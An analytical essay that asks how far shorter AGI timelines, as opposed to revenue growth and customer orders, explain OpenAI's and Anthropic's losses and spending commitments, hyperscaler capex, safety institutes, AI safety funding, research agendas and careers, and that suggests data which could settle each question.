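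The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both expect AGI soon, so that belief can't explain why OpenAI loses so much more money. In the third quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, while Anthropic lost $567 million on $17 billion (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026). Anthropic's revenue would be somewhat smaller under OpenAI's accounting, because Anthropic counts all sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026).

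### What came before the sales

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computers, so their spending on research and computing is a better measure than their capex. OpenAI's spending figures combine research and development with the cost of serving customers, while Anthropic's cover only computing and infrastructure, so the two companies' ratios aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's revenue figures come from leaked audited accounts described in RTTNews' *OpenAI Revenue Surges To $13 Bln, But Losses Continue To Mount* (2026). Anthropic's figures come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026), except its 2025 revenue, which comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

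| | Revenue | Spending | Spending per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | $10.5 billion | $2.83 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $26.7 billion | $2.04 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | $1.59 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | almost $9 billion | $0.55 |

Spending came well before sales at both companies, and sales have been catching up. In 2024, the five hyperscalers raised their capital spending by $76 billion, about 20 times OpenAI's revenue that year. An increase that large had to be based on a belief about future demand. That belief need not have involved AGI, since correctly expecting chatbots to sell well in 2026 would have been enough.

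OpenAI still depends on investors' expectations. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that OpenAI earned about $6 billion while GPT-5 was its main model, from August to December 2025, and spent $4 billion on the computing needed to run its models. That left $2 billion, before staff and other costs, towards the $19 billion it spent on research that year. According to the market research firm Sacra, the *Financial Times* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more than it would take in from 2026 to 2030.

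The order of events more firmly rules out sales as a cause of the changes outside the companies. OpenAI's recurring revenue was only about $2 billion a year in 2023, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Annual Recurring Revenue Tripled to $20 Billion in 2025*. By the end of 2023, Britain and the United States had announced their safety institutes, Biden had signed his executive order, and donors had been paying for AI safety research for years. Better models, and above all the fame of ChatGPT, may have led governments to act, but they can't explain the earliest safety grants, which came from people who already believed that AI might transform the world within 20 years.

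### How much of the spending customers have already ordered

A cloud company doesn't need a view on AGI to build capacity that customers have already signed for. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that the company was not investing about $200 billion in 2026 "on a hunch". He said customers had already committed to "a substantial portion" of that year's capital spending for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, but gave no percentage. The table compares signed orders with planned capital spending for the current year.

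| | Signed orders | Planned capex | Orders as a multiple of capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft | $1,700 billion | about $590 billion | 2.9 |
| Oracle | $664 billion | $92.5 billion | 7.2 |
| CoreWeave | $132.5 billion | $37–39 billion | 3.5 |
| Meta | none reported | $135–145 billion | – |

The Oracle figure comes from *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B* (Moadel, 2026). Orders are several times a year's spending, but customers pay for them over many years, and the companies don't publish how much is due when. Outsiders therefore can't work out what share of the 2026 spending customers had already agreed to pay for. Of the three companies in Cahn's debt-funded group, only Meta lacks a large order book. It has raised its own future spending commitments by $125 billion to $825 billion, according to *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech's strong earnings*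 (The Business Times, 2026).

Many of the orders come from companies that expect AGI soon. Anthropic has committed $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, and OpenAI has committed over $100 billion to Amazon. If the $1.7 trillion includes all of these commitments, the two companies account for at least a fifth of it.

Their orders could still be ordinary commercial bets. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. The $69.8 billion is roughly a year of sales at its third-quarter rate. Spread over ten years, the total is about $90 billion a year. If computing keeps taking 55 cents of each dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need about 2.4 times its current sales to cover that. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly 14 times that of a year earlier, so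 its managers could have signed these commitments without expecting AGI.

The bet is still risky. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Anthropic must pay for much of this capacity whether it uses it or not, while many of its customers can leave at any time. One contract, with SpaceX, lets Anthropic withdraw with 90 days' notice starting in 2027, which limits its losses if it is wrong about when AGI will arrive.

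### Discounting what people say

Executives gain from sounding confident, so their public statements are weaker evidence of their beliefs than they seem. Suppose 90% of executives who expect AGI soon say so in public, and 60% of those who don't expect it say so anyway because it attracts money and staff. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that a particular executive expected AGI soon should raise that estimate only to 60% after hearing the executive say so.

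Commercial reasons should be discounted in the same way, because Jassy needs shareholders to think that the orders are solid, just as a start-up needs its investors to think that AGI is close. Figures need checking too. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. The Paypers describes $70 billion as OpenAI's projection for the end of the year, so the gap may come partly from confusing a forecast with a result.

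Statements deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's interest. Anthropic had good reason to sound like a normal company in its prospectus, since the law punishes misleading claims there, and thezvi thinks it played down the danger of its technology. Yet by his reading, its core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and it tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there. A belief about rapid progress is therefore part of its plan, not only its publicity. Meta's executives admitted that they had committed at least $100 billion with little more than a hunch that their models would work. That embarrassing admission is also credible, but it suggests they acted more from fear of missing out than on a forecast.

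Coefficient Giving's reasons are easier to believe because, as a funder, it has no share price to raise by saying that AGI is near. But it says that better models and AI companies' higher revenue shortened its timelines, so these indirectly caused some of the change in giving that came from its beliefs.

### A verdict for each domain

The table compares what happened with what would have happened if AGI forecasts had kept their 2020 dates while models and sales improved as they did. The confidence column shows how likely each judgement is to hold up if better data becomes available.

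| Domain | Effect of shorter timelines | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' capex | Perhaps a sixth of 2026 spending | Low |
| Valuations of companies without products | Large | Medium |
| AI safety institutes | Small on whether they exist, moderate on what they test | Medium |
| Laws for frontier models | Small | Medium |
| AI safety funding | Large, especially since 2025 | Fairly high |
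| Research agendas | Moderate | Medium |
| Careers | Large for people already worried about AI, very small for others | Low |

The figure for capex is a rough guess. It assumes that short timelines explain half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's orders from the three big cloud companies and half of Meta's spending, which together come to about $130 billion of the five companies' $820 billion. Attributing all of those orders and all of Meta's spending to short timelines would give about a third. Counting OpenAI's other orders would raise the figure, and excluding orders that the two companies would have placed anyway to serve paying customers would lower it. Order books published by customer and year would narrow the range. OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal demand forecasts would narrow it further if they separated the capacity wanted for selling current kinds of products from the capacity wanted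 for building AGI.

Sales can't explain the price of a company like Safe Superintelligence, which has none. In the simple model used earlier, moving the median date for AGI from 2031 back to 2045 would cut a $32 billion valuation to about $13 billion. But the company's price rose sixfold in a period when public forecasts weren't shortening, so it's unclear whether a change in timelines caused the rise. Investors' spreadsheets from each funding round would show whether they had changed their expected date for AGI, their estimate of its value or their opinion of the founder. Studies of government bond yields don't settle the question, because they show that AI news affects yields but not that investors expect AGI soon.

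Governments founded the AI safety institutes after ChatGPT came out, and lost interest in safety while forecasts still put AGI close. So timelines played a small role in founding the institutes and a larger one in choosing their tests, such as whether a model could escape human control. The briefing papers that British ministers read in spring 2023 would settle much of this. The scientists who challenged Ursula von der Leyen obtained similar documents from the European Commission. For the laws, it would help to ask the legislators who voted on them what year they expected AGI. If those who answered 2060 supported the bills as often as those who answered 2030, timelines had little to do with the result.

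Safety funding passes more of the tests than anything else. It began before large sales and grew while the Metaculus date was moving later, and its funders reasoned explicitly about dates. The main reason for doubt is that the same donors also sped up their giving to global health. Coefficient could resolve this by rescoring its 2026 grants with the dates it used in 2020 and checking which would still qualify.

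Besides shorter timelines, researchers had another reason to turn to experiments, because the models had become worth experimenting on. A survey could separate the two reasons by telling half of a group of alignment researchers to assume AGI in 2031 and the other half to assume 2045, then asking everyone to rank the same projects. The effect on careers is harder to measure because people rarely record why they applied for a job or course. The training programme MATS could ask all applicants when they expect AGI, then ask a year later what they are doing. The answers could show whether people who expected AGI sooner left other careers, and whether rejected applicants went back to them.
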